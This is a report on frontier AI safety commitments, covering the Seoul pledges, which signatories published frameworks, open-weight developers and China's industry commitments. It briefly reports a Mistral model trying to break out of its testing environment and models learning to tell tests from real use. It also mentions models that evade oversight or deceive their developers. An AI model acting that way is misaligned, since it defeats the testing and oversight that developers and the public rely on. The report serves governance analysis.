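# Safety commitments among open-weight, smaller and non-Western frontier AI developers

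## What counts as a safety commitment, and which developers lack one

A frontier AI safety commitment is a public promise by a developer of highly capable AI models about how it will handle their most serious risks. Some companies make these commitments jointly, by signing a list of pledges at a summit or through an industry association. Some also write their own safety framework, which sets out the severe risks they test for, the test results that would lead them to act, and what they would then do. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

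A frontier model is a general-purpose model with abilities at or near the best of its time. It can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out many other kinds of task. A model that led the field two years ago is now behind the frontier, but it can still do everything it could when it was released.

The severe risks that matter here are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with a model, for instance by breaking into computer systems. Loss of control is harm done by a system that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that government ministers at the May 2024 summit gave examples of both, citing a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and a model able to evade human oversight. Minor versions of loss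 of control already appear in testing. According to CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model*, a vice president of the French developer Mistral told Reuters in October 2026 that the company's new model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that software had contained the attempts.

### From the first frameworks to Seoul

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came up with the idea of a safety framework in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first pilot to September of that year, when Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In November 2023, governments held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where four major developers agreed to let their models be tested before release.

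At the next summit, hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks. Four more companies have since joined. As of December 2025, METR listed twelve published frameworks.

### How a framework works, step by step

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help people carry out cyberattacks. It starts by describing a threat model, a plausible path from one of the model's abilities to a harm. For example, a criminal group with modest skills might ask the model to find an unknown flaw in widely used software and then write the code that exploits it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies, reports that Anthropic's Mythos system has already found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities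 across nearly every major operating system and browser, and written working exploits without human guidance, at a cost that could fall below $50 a run.

Next, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which the developer must act. OpenAI uses two. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" when it presents a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route with no ready precedent. Anthropic also has two tiers for cyberattacks, one for meaningful assistance to an attacker and one for operations that the model carries out entirely on its own. Both companies define these thresholds in words, so someone has to judge when a model meets them.

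Meta first gives a model a suite of simpler hacking challenges. A model that scores below a set mark is rated moderate risk or lower, and one that scores higher goes on to a harder suite. Testers have to try hard to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks state an intention to do this. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so even a thorough test can miss a dangerous ability.

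If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards against the harm. It can train the model to refuse requests for attack code, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for signs of abuse, or restrict the strongest version to customers whose identity it has checked. It also has to protect the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because a thief who copies them gets the model without most of these protections. OpenAI has committed to identifying the ways harm could occur, choosing safeguards for each, and measuring whether they work.

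The last step is to hold the model back if the safeguards fall short, and without it the other steps would have little force. OpenAI says that it does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and that at the Critical level it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

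In practice, the company decides what "sufficiently" means. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leadership can override the group, a power that the Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, found the commitments so vague that outsiders can hardly predict a company's decisions from them or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. A published framework therefore constrains a company less than the five steps suggest, though critics can still quote it.

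### Open-weight developers, fast followers and holdouts

Most of the safeguards above depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, then run and modify it outside the developer's control. That hardware may be expensive. The examples Mistral supplies for its largest model run on eight graphics processors, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Open-weight models are also not always open-source in the usual sense. Mistral's licence lets people retrain the model and use it commercially, but requires a separate licence to offer it to others as a service.

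A fast follower is a developer that reaches a given level of ability within months of the leaders, often at lower cost. How closely it follows depends on the task. Mistral reported in October 2026 that in a blind comparison of coding answers, graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral's new model, Mistral Large 4, on 78% of prompts. Earlier that month, Mistral had said the same model ranked among the world's top five on an index of cybersecurity skill. That ranking is partly due to other companies' caution. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra score near zero on one test in the index, which involves reproducing a real vulnerability and then repairing it, because they refuse the task.

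A holdout is a capable developer with no published framework for severe risks, or with one too thin to constrain it. People often wrongly treat "holdout" and "open-weight developer" as the same label. Meta has a framework that covers open-weight releases, including the risk that attackers retrain a model to change its behaviour. A company that keeps its weights private can also be a holdout.

### Promise, document and conduct

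A developer can sign a safety promise, publish a safety framework or follow safety practices without doing the other two. Anthropic had a framework eight months before the Seoul commitments existed. Of the four developers that agreed at Bletchley to give access to their models before release, three had reportedly not yet given it to the British government's AI safety institute by late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

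Mistral shows that a developer can also follow safety practices without a framework. On 6 October 2026 it offered Mistral Large 4 as a preview through its own service and withheld the weights. Over the following weeks, cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities ran adversarial tests on a less restricted version to find out what it could do. Mistral published the weights on 29 October and reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three sets of test prompts. A developer with a framework might have staged its release in much the same way.

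However, the refusal figure comes from Mistral and describes the model as released, before anyone has modified it. Mistral also promised to release the weights by the end of the month while outside testing was still under way. It has published no threshold, so nobody outside the company can say what test results would have led it to break that promise.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as a speaker explains in *The EU Code of Practice*. So a developer may have a framework that regulators can read but the public cannot. If a company has published no document, that is good evidence that outsiders cannot hold it to anything specific, but weaker evidence that it has no internal rules.

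### Four kinds of gap

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, never signed the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as of December 2025, lists the companies with published frameworks and the Seoul signatories without one, and DeepSeek is in neither group. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, also found no public framework from DeepSeek, only its signature to a set of Chinese industry commitments. DeepSeek has therefore not broken a Seoul promise, but it has not told the public which results would lead it to withhold a model.

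Mistral was among the first sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments, but two years later the Future of Life Institute still found no safety framework from the company. Its leadership may not share the concern behind the commitments. When American executives said in September 2026 that AI could threaten humanity's existence, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the comments self-serving.

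The problem at xAI, the American company that makes the Grok models, is the content of its framework. Unlike most rivals, xAI set numerical thresholds in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, covering biological and chemical risks and loss of control. Yet the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied these thresholds to particular threats or safeguards, and that no procedure connected a breach to a decision about release. It called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". For other dangers xAI cited benchmarks without setting a threshold, so the cyberattack example would not get past the second step. METR does credit xAI with capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. The two findings are compatible, because METR recorded whether an element was present, while the Institute's reviewers asked whether it would change what the company does, which is the better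 test of a commitment.

Anthropic published its safety commitments early and later weakened them. METR's *Published company policies* traces its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.0 in February 2026, with several revisions since. The Future of Life Institute has asked Anthropic to reverse version 3.0's retreat from its commitments to pause. It also observed that Anthropic now promises less ambitious measures for itself than it recommends for the whole industry. Even so, the Institute's panel gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of the nine companies. Anthropic falls short of its own earlier promises, so it should not be grouped with developers that have published nothing.

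DeepSeek and Mistral are holdouts by any definition. Whether xAI is one depends on how much weight a reader gives to a document that requires no action when its thresholds are crossed. Anthropic is not a holdout, though its case shows that a company can revise a voluntary framework whenever it likes.

### The question about the least careful developer

If most leading developers are careful, does the least careful capable one still determine how much risk everyone bears?

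The word "capable" matters in that question because a company with no framework and a weak model adds little danger, however careless it is. The answer therefore depends partly on how soon followers reach the abilities that worry the leaders. "Careful" has to refer to conduct, since what developers do can differ from what their documents say in the ways just described. "Determine" is the strongest of the three terms. A careless developer plausibly adds some risk to the world, but it determines the level only if extra care by everyone else would hardly lower the total.

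A developer without safety commitments could undermine other developers' efforts to prevent misuse, because an attacker whom one company's model refuses can turn to another company's model. At first sight, loss of control seems to work differently. A leading developer's own system can fail whatever its rivals do, so that developer's care reduces this risk even if others make no commitments.

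## The Seoul commitments and which signatories kept them

If the least careful capable developer can undo the others' precautions, an obvious remedy is for all of them to make the same promise. The Seoul commitments were a broad attempt at this. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed alongside some of the largest American developers. One signatory was Zhipu (now Z.ai), a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

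### What the signatories promised

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments grouped under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage severe risks effectively. To achieve it, they promise to:

1. assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
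2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close each model comes to them;
3. explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds;
4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold;
5. keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

The second outcome, accountability, has a single commitment, to assign people and resources to the work. Under the third, transparency, companies promise to publish how they are carrying out the commitments and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics are involved.

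The duty to define intolerable risk matters most because the other commitments depend on it. A company has to explain how it set its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached the thresholds. In the cyberattack example, a company might call it intolerable for a model to let a criminal with modest skills shut down a hospital's network, and then name the test results that would show the model could do so. A company can base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards already in place or where it plans to use the model.

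The fourth commitment contains the strongest promise, that a company will continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. If no safeguards can achieve that, the company will not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". The promise covers training as well as release, so a company could not meet it just by keeping a dangerous model in-house.

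The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, a little under nine months after the Seoul announcement. The signatories also affirmed a list of good practices that a company can follow without writing a framework, such as adversarial testing, protecting unreleased weights from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and video.

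### What the text leaves to each company

Each company decides which risks are severe, where its thresholds lie, which tests to run and when a safeguard is adequate. A company that sets its thresholds high enough will never have to stop developing or deploying a model. Governments contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations at the same summit had agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, but the companies did not commit to adopting any thresholds those governments produced.

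Companies may also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should share what they withhold with trusted parties, including their home governments. The text names no body to check this and sets no penalty for failing to share.

Two gaps in the commitments matter especially for open-weight developers and fast followers. The security provisions cover unreleased weights, but there is no equivalent guidance for developers after they publish their weights. The commitments also apply only to frontier models, defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company can argue that its own models are not covered.

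Finally, companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. The scope of this permission is unclear. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A company that trained a model above its own threshold because a rival was doing the same would appear to break the fourth commitment. It could cite the permission to change in its defence, but that permission covers its approach to meeting the three outcomes, which sounds more like freedom to change methods than to drop a promise. On that reading, a company that published on time could still fall out of compliance later.

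### The publication record

01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined the original sixteen signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) recorded the additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, though the companies may have agreed earlier.

In the table below, "yes" under open weights means that a company has released the weights of at least one general-purpose language model, with an example in brackets. The publication record comes mainly from METR, which keeps the most widely used list. Several exact dates come from a copy of METR's index in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. "By March 2025" marks frameworks that METR had counted by then.

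| Signatory | Home country | Open weights | What it published, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | No | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023; version 3.4 in 2026 |
| OpenAI | United States | Yes (gpt-oss) | Preparedness Framework, December 2023; version 2, April 2025 |
| Google | United States | Yes (Gemma) | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024; version 3, September 2025 |
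| Meta | United States | Yes (Llama) | Frontier AI Framework, 3 February 2025; Advanced AI Scaling Framework by June 2026 |
| Microsoft | United States | Yes (Phi) | Frontier Governance Framework, 8 February 2025 |
| Amazon | United States | No | Frontier Model Safety Framework, by March 2025 |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes (Command R) | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, by March 2025 |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Yes (Jais) | Frontier AI Safety Framework, by March 2025 |
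| Magic | United States | No | AGI Readiness Policy, by March 2025 |
| Naver | South Korea | Yes (HyperCLOVA X SEED) | AI Safety Framework, by March 2025 |
| Nvidia | United States | Yes (Nemotron) | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, by March 2025 |
| xAI | United States | Yes (Grok-1) | Risk Management Framework, draft by March 2025; revised August 2025 |
| IBM | United States | Yes (Granite) | Partial: a summary of its existing AI governance practices |
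| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | No | Partial: an on-device AI Safety Framework |
| 01.AI | China | Yes (Yi) | Nothing as of December 2025 |
| Inflection AI | United States | No | Nothing as of December 2025 |
| MiniMax | China | Yes (M3) | Nothing as of December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Yes (Falcon) | Nothing as of December 2025 |
| Mistral | France | Yes (Mistral Large 3) | Nothing as of June 2026 |
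| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | Yes (GLM-5.3) | Nothing as of June 2026 |

The deadline had some effect. Meta and Microsoft both published frameworks in the week before the Paris summit, and Nvidia, which an earlier version of METR's list showed as not yet having published, did so by March. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and the same number in December, so the remaining companies did not catch up later that year.

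The documents from IBM and Samsung do not fill the gap. IBM described how it already governs AI but did not include a framework for managing severe risks. Samsung's document concerns AI that runs on the device itself, and a model small enough for a phone is among the least likely to cause the harms that the commitments were meant to prevent.

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded the frameworks soon after the deadline and concluded that companies had fallen short. But the group credited several of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

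By mid-2026 the leading signatories had revised their safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute still found none from Z.ai or Mistral. It did not examine 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi. METR found no frameworks from those four in December 2025, though any of them could have published one since.

The next summit in the series, held in India in February 2026, does not seem to have replaced or extended the duty to publish a framework. Four months later, the Future of Life Institute reviewed companies' voluntary commitments using the Seoul text, the EU's code of practice and a reporting scheme run by the G7 group of rich democracies. Its standard for severe risks was still the Seoul text. The review included no pledge from India, though companies may have made promises there on other subjects.

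### Does openness explain the silence?

The signatories that published nothing are only slightly more likely to have released open weights than those that did publish. Five of the six that published nothing have released them, all except Inflection, compared with nine of the twelve that published.

The case that openness explains which signatories kept their commitments is stronger if "open" covers only developers that publish the weights of their most capable models. Mistral and Z.ai do this, while OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have released the weights of smaller models but kept their best systems private. Openness could plausibly matter because a closed developer whose model crosses a threshold can add monitoring or restrict access and still sell the model. An open-weight developer may have little choice but to withhold the weights, so it gives up more by promising to act at a threshold.

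Releasing open weights may make a company more reluctant to publish a safety framework, but it does not prevent the company from doing so. Meta published its framework when its main models were the open Llama models, and Nvidia has both a framework and open models. The closest comparison is in the United Arab Emirates, between the AI company G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Both are based in Abu Dhabi and have released weights, but G42 wrote a detailed framework and the Institute published none.

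A company's size explains even less about whether it has a framework. Magic, a start-up that builds models for writing software, has one, while IBM and Samsung, which have far greater resources, produced only partial documents. The capability of a company's models explains no more than its size. Naver and Cohere have frameworks, but Z.ai, whose models are much closer to the frontier, does not.

Home country predicts which signatories published a framework better than any of these factors. None of the three Chinese companies had published one when METR checked in December 2025, compared with nine of the eleven American ones. Three companies are too few to prove much, and METR found no framework from the French company Mistral either. The Seoul deadline may have mattered less to Chinese developers because their industry association drew up its own commitments in December 2024.

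The lack of a penalty applies to all twenty signatories, so it cannot explain why some published and others did not. It does explain why those that did not publish could stay silent for so long. MiniMax offers a small test of what happens when disclosure is a legal duty. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and MiniMax met this duty for its M3 model. AIAL's *Minimax M3* (2026) evaluates that summary. MiniMax can therefore write documents for foreign readers when a law requires them, but publishing a training-data summary is a smaller commitment than promising to stop, and this is only one case.

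The most likely explanation combines the two. Without a penalty, a company publishes a framework only if people whose opinion matters to it, such as customers, its home government or its own staff, expect one. American developers faced more of that pressure than Chinese ones.

### What the lesser-known frameworks contain

Publishing a framework is the most visible part of what the signatories promised, but not all of it. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google get most of the attention, but those of G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and Cohere are better evidence of what developers behind the leaders will commit to. The table shows which elements METR found in each.

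| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Timing of tests | Intention to draw out a model's full abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No | No |

G42's framework is as complete on METR's checklist as those of the largest American developers. It covers biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Its biological thresholds include a model that enables someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a weapon, and one that helps design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. The general wording is looser, since G42 promises strict measures when a model's capabilities "could facilitate" cybersecurity threats, a description that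 could fit an ordinary programming assistant. Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, said in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI co-wrote the framework, which suggests that a company behind the frontier can get a complete one written if it wants to.

Magic names four dangers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, biological weapons, and models that replicate and sustain themselves without human help. A model reaches the biological threshold if a non-expert could use it to make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert could use it to make a novel biological threat. Magic calls its capability levels "illustrative" and promises to develop detailed tests with experts before it deploys frontier coding models. Until then, it relies heavily on benchmark scores. METR found conditions under which Magic would halt development but none for halting deployment, which leaves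 a gap if a danger is discovered after training.

Naver, South Korea's largest search company, is one of the few signatories to name loss of control as a separate risk, alongside misuse such as making biochemical weapons. It commits to testing at set times and gives conditions for withholding a model from deployment. METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's framework, but this alone does not break the Seoul commitments, because Naver could base its decisions on estimates of risk. The lack of security measures is a more serious gap, because the Seoul text explicitly mentions protecting model weights and Naver's is the only one of the twelve frameworks in which METR found no provision for doing so.

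Nvidia sorts models into risk categories by capability, intended use and autonomy. The dangers it lists include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and unlawful discrimination on a large scale. Rating a model by its intended use works better for products Nvidia controls than for open-weight models, which anyone who downloads them can use for something else. Nvidia has conditions for halting development, but METR found no schedule for the tests that would show when to halt.

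The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, deals mostly with malicious uses, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. A company serving banks or insurers has good reason to worry about these harms, but METR found no capability thresholds in the framework and no conditions for halting development or deployment. On the central Seoul commitments, Cohere is closer to IBM, which METR does not count as having a framework, than to G42, which METR does count.

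It is less clear who at these companies can stop a release. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, but it was recording an intention to set up oversight, which is weaker than giving a named person or committee the authority to block a release.

Twelve of the twenty signatories kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework. The promise covers both developing and deploying a model, so a framework that fulfils it needs conditions for halting each. By METR's count, only six frameworks have both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The Future of Life Institute says the first four companies have since weakened their pledges to pause. It did not examine Microsoft or G42.

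### Does a company behind the frontier need less?

A company well behind the frontier has a reasonable case for doing less. If stronger models are already available, its own model adds little danger. Testing for biological or cyber risks takes specialists whom a small developer may not have, and their time might be better spent on the harms its customers face. METR accepts part of this argument, since it offers an example framework for developers of "pre-frontier" AI. The definition in the Seoul text also supports the argument, because models that do not match the most advanced ones fall outside the commitments.

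Z.ai has used similar reasoning. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company, then called Zhipu, said it had an internal plan for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. It preferred not to publish the plan because its models had not yet reached that level.

The argument's weakness is that it rests on how a model compares with its rivals, while the harm depends on what the model can do. Suppose a leading model becomes able to help amateurs write working attack code, and its developer adds strict safeguards. A year later, a follower releases a model with the same ability. By then the leading models are more capable, so the follower's model is not a frontier model under the Seoul definition. It can still write the attack code, and it may lack the earlier model's safeguards. A follower can therefore stay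 outside the commitments indefinitely, even as its models reach successive dangerous levels of capability.

Z.ai's recent models show that this problem is real. NIST, the American standards agency, tested GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards let it help develop cyber exploits and block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. NIST also found that GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, better than other Chinese open-weight models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, is considerably better at hacking. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting vulnerabilities and leads on CyberGym, a test of finding them. These are Z.ai's own figures, but the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate the model's dangers except to impress security customers.

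Z.ai also reported that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training. This undermines the case for waiting to write a framework until a company catches up with the leaders, because the company may unintentionally catch up on one dangerous ability early. When that happened to Z.ai in August 2026, it had to improvise. It sensibly delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

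MiniMax is in a similar position by its own account. It claims that M3 beats GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming skill. A high programming score does not show that a model is dangerous, and developers tend to choose flattering comparisons. Still, MiniMax cannot easily advertise M3 as a rival to the best American models and also claim to be too far behind to need a framework.

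The argument is more persuasive for companies such as Samsung or Inflection, if their models really are well behind. They could still make a conditional promise, as Magic did when it committed to having detailed tests ready before deploying a frontier coding model. Such a promise requires little of a company while its models are weak. The company also sets its criteria for withholding a model before it has a finished one and customers waiting for it.

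## The Chinese industry commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments. Only three of them, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, have also signed the Seoul commitments. The other fourteen include DeepSeek and Alibaba, both major developers of open-weight models.

### Who wrote the commitments and who signed

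The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted the commitments and published them through the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), according to CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) reports that AIIA had 1,439 member organisations by early 2026.

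Singer (2025) argued in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the link to a ministry gives the commitments more weight than an ordinary trade association could. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an industry pledge, and China later used that work as the basis for its regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might therefore treat the 2024 commitments as advance notice of regulation, even though breaking them carries no penalty.

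The seventeen signatories fall roughly into four groups:

- large technology companies: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine;
- newer developers of language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- older AI companies: SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm;
- telecoms and security companies: China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and 360 Security Technology.

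ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is on the list only through Volcano Engine, its cloud-computing unit. The commitments concern safety work "within the enterprise", so it is unclear whether they bind the teams elsewhere in ByteDance that train its models.

Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, did not sign. It was already a serious competitor, and Singer credited both it and DeepSeek with reasoning models that rivalled OpenAI's o1. Xiaomi, which was then mainly a phone maker but has since released its own open-weight models, did not sign either. Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, which make phones, network equipment or security products, had joined by July 2025. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026, so neither Moonshot nor Xiaomi had joined by then. Neither company signed the Seoul commitments, the other main set of promises.

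### The six promises

The first promise in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) is that a company will name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialist team and manage risk throughout development and deployment. The company also promises to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to take appropriate safety measures when it releases a model openly.

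The second promise is to test models before every release or update, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. For large models, companies prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Such tests would show whether a hospital or bank can rely on the model. The clause does not mention testing whether the model can help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, though a company could include this in its red-teaming.

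The third and fourth promises are mostly conventional information security. Companies promise to look for poisoned training data, which someone has tampered with to corrupt the model, and to encrypt business data and restrict access to it. They also promise to run regular penetration tests on their infrastructure and to plan their response to security incidents, with responsibilities assigned in advance.

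Under the fifth promise, companies disclose their safety measures and explain a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. They can use model documentation or a service agreement to warn the public of risks.

The sixth commitment is to do safety research and publish the findings. It covers bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in robots and in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. This is the closest the commitments come to addressing loss of control, and companies promise only to study the problem.

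### Thresholds, frameworks and halting

The table sets the Chinese promises beside their nearest equivalents from Seoul.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Throughout a model's life, with red-teaming before each release or update |
| Thresholds | Levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | "Baselines" that each company defines, with no reference to severe risk |
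| Safeguards | An explanation of how safeguards keep risk within the thresholds | Clear processes and measures for reducing risk |
| Halting | No development or deployment if risk cannot be kept below the thresholds | None |
| Accountability | People and resources assigned to the work | A named leader and a specialist team |
| Publication | A safety framework, due by February 2025 | Safety measures, model limitations and risks, with no deadline |
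| Security | Protection of unreleased weights | Protection of data and infrastructure, with no mention of weights |
| Open release | No specific provision | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Research and investment | Continued investment in managing risk | Research on frontier uses such as agents and robots |

The Chinese commitments contain no capability thresholds, no duty to publish a safety framework and no promise to halt. The baselines in the first promise are the nearest thing to a threshold. The Chinese phrase is closer in meaning to "baselines that fit actual needs" than to "realistic baselines". A company could set its baseline at the point where a model helps an amateur write attack code, but it could also choose an acceptable error rate for a customer-service chatbot. Either way, it has not promised to do anything in particular if a model fails to meet the baseline.

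Suppose a signatory discovers before release that its new model can write working attack code for people with modest skills. Under the commitments, it should have a team that looks for such problems, a process for reducing the risk and a warning in the documentation. With those in place, it could publish the weights without clearly breaking any of the six promises. A Seoul signatory in the same position would at least have to explain why the risk was below its threshold.

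The Chinese commitments are more demanding than the Seoul commitments on some subjects. Singer noted that they have fuller requirements for data and infrastructure, and that they include a provision on open-source releases, which the Seoul commitments lack. In July 2025, CAICT and partners including Ant Group and the British Standards Institution followed up on that provision with an initiative on the safety of open-source models. City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) lists the initiative's four principles as safety standards, secure infrastructure, responsible use and inclusive international collaboration, none of which specifies when a developer should keep its weights private.

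CAICT knew about thresholds when it left them out of the commitments. When it asked signatories for details of their safety work in early 2025, it referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Its 2026 report advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and gives OpenAI's framework as an example. But the report's summary of the Seoul commitments describes a promise to complete specified tests before release, and omits both the thresholds and the promise to halt.

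Singer suggested that red lines could look too restrictive to a government keen to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. That may explain why the commercial pledge has none, but red lines are not taboo in China. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a framework with red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. No Chinese company has published red lines of its own. When they signed the Seoul commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to set such limits and stop at them, but METR had found no framework from any of the three by December 2025.

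### What the companies disclosed

CAICT gave signatories until 15 March 2025 to report how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. By July, eighteen companies, reportedly including DeepSeek, had disclosed practices under the six headings. CAICT and AIIA put summaries of 43 common practices on a new website.

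Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) judged the summaries "relatively generic", with little insight into what individual companies do. The examples in CAICT's own report are no more specific. China Mobile has issued internal guidance on AI risks, Alibaba has set out compliance points for personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property, and Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI safety. These examples show that the companies have people and procedures in place, but not which dangerous abilities they test for or what they would do if they found one.

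Still, eighteen companies answered CAICT within seven months of the signing, while only twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories have published a framework. CAICT asked for much less, so the comparison makes the Chinese response look better than it was. But CAICT was also collecting the answers, and the Seoul commitments assigned no one to do that.

### Was there a second round?

CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the release of a revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that represents China in international discussions of AI safety.

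The first five promises stayed the same. The sixth now includes assessing how people might abuse AI systems "in frontier fields" and preventing such abuse in high-risk scenarios, but does not specify the fields or scenarios. A new seventh promise covers international cooperation, public education and training. The revision strengthened the language on misuse but removed the earlier references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements", so the current text does not explicitly mention loss of control.

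Observers disagree about what this document was. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) calls it a second round of commitments and points out that DeepSeek and other important companies were absent. If DeepSeek had declined to renew its promise, that would be a bad sign. The other reading is that the document was AIIA's plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek had recently disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

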